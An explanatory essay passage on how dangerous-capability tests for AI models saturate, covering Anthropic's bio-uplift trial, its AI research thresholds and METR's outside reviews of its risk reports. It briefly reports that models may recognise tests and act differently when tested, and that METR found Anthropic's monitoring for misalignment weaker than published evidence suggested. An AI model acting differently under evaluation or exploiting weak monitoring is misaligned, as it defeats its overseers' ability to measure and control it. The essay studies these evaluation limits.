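The tasks in these tests are usually easier than causing the harm itself. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide a novice through growing one, so a failure is reassuring. A perfect score is much less informative, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, and would have to complete many steps that the test leaves out.

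As models improve, harmless ones also start to pass. Suppose evaluators think a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and that any model with the ability would pass their test 95% of the time. The table shows how they should update their estimate after the test.

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
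| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

With a limit of 1%, the test in the top row clears any model that fails it, but the test in the bottom row can't clear any model. Passing the bottom-row test leaves the estimate almost where it started, at 10.5%, so a pass isn't evidence of danger either. Saturation in CASP means that the organisers can no longer measure progress, whereas here it means that the company can no longer use the test to justify going without safeguards. The company then has to find a harder test, rely on other evidence or assume that the ability is present.

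A low score can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model was also trying to do well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its Claude models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested could behave differently than it would in use.

### Biological weapons and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first decided to add stronger safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its policy had set the threshold the year before as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The policy did not specify a test score for this threshold.

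Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes one of the tests, in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The internet group's plans scored an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group's averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk, and that the risk would stay acceptable if scores improved by up to 2.8 times.

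The result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic did not clear Opus 4. It said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer clearly rule this out, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. That was sensible, because each group had only about ten people. If the internet group's true average had been 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have exceeded 2.8.

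The trial also couldn't have shown a fivefold improvement, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans from the other group would have scored only four times as much. A trial like this can show a fivefold improvement only if the people without AI score 20% or less, so the better they do, the harder it is to detect a dangerous model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still gives this kind of evidence as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei cites "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people. He also cites potential attempts to misuse Anthropic's models for bioweapons, which the company blocked.

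Once a company stops claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability, its case for safety depends on safeguards, which can fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

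### AI research and the shrinking supply of hard tests

Companies also test whether models can do AI research. They worry that models could speed up the development of their successors until people no longer have time to make each one safe. Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic considered a fourfold speedup equivalent to four to eight hours of work by a human expert. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025. Six months later, Anthropic reported a 16.5-fold speedup for Claude Opus 4.5, well above the fourfold mark it had set before testing that model.

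Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 4.5 could not replace a researcher. That judgement was consistent with the test result, because a day's work on one well-defined problem is much easier than a researcher's whole job. But the test could support the judgement only while models failed it.

By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most such tests were saturated. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, explains in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's judgement about automated research and development rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

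A survey of sixteen people can't rule out much. Even if they were a random sample and all of them had answered that the model couldn't do the work, as many as 17% of similar staff could disagree. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the survey's wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This mistake makes little difference to the statistics, but it favoured the conclusion the company wanted to reach.

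METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of this evidence appeared only after the model's release, so that evidence could not have justified releasing it.

METR soon had the same difficulty with its own tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. One reason was that the model had misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research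 task. METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic.

For the next model, Mythos 5.1, information from Anthropic had become the main evidence. METR (2026) lists scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, supplemented by a few tests that METR ran itself over ten business days. An outside evaluator that depends on the company for most of its evidence can check the company's reasoning but can't easily check its facts. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

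#### From pass marks to overall judgements

Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new version as putting less weight on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This suits a company whose tests have saturated, since a threshold is of little use when every new model exceeds it. The change also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken its own rules.

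Mowshowitz lists Nathan Calvin's related criticism that the new version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

A numerical threshold remained for AI research, and Anthropic updated it before the August report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". This answers one of METR's earlier objections, that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. But Anthropic now had to compare its actual progress with an estimate of its progress without AI, which nobody can observe.

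Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. According to the investor site Webull, the company explained that its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate". Anthropic expressed more doubt in the unpublished version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

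An estimate of 1.97 can't rule out a true value of 2, just as a statistical tie can't establish that bots forecast as well as people. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

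METR made its own estimate during a longer investigation at Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.7 times. At the upper end of the interval, the same calculation gives 2.4, well over the threshold, so the estimate doesn't rule out that Anthropic had crossed it. But including other developers' models lowers the overall figure to 1.4, so the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed it either. Many of the benchmarks in the index are saturating, which could hide some of the acceleration.

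### METR's review of the misalignment risk

METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the same rating as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it mainly on the models' limited abilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

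They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

One can reasonably agree with a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it, but the agreement may not last. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also accepted a low estimate of risk partly because the models' abilities were limited. Models have since become much more capable, and the tests that would show whether their abilities are still limited are saturating. If the next model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety will depend on the monitoring and training that Jurkovic and colleagues found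 less convincing.

### How METR's position differs from a CASP assessor's

A CASP assessor compares each prediction with a measured structure. METR's reviewers have no equivalent, because nobody can stage a catastrophe to test whether a model would cause it. They have to judge an argument about risk, and the evidence they can see depends on METR's agreement with the company.

| | CASP assessor | METR's misalignment review | METR's assessment of AI research |
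|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Predictions and measured structures | Anthropic's internal report | Eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews and internal data |
| Participant's control over publication | None over the scores | Anthropic could veto or redact the review | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| What happened | CASP publishes all predictions and scores | No redactions; minor changes after feedback | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

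Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and write that they did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The longer assessment gave METR much better access but left readers with less to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing research secrets could increase the risk METR was there to assess. But without that evidence, the public has to trust METR, whereas anyone can recalculate a CASP assessor's scores.

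CASP keeps its assessors apart from the participants, but METR's staff have to work closely with the people whose claims they check. METR took no payment for the longer assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that such precautions don't make METR independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

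The point about authority is hard to dispute. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, while CASP's assessors don't face that pressure under its rules. The reviews are better evidence of how METR behaves under this pressure than the social ties are, and they include several findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred not to see published. But in each of these reviews METR agreed that the risk was low, so they can't show what it would do if it disagreed with the company's overall rating.

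Anthropic has since loosened some of the terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October the company announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto their publishing of their risk analysis.
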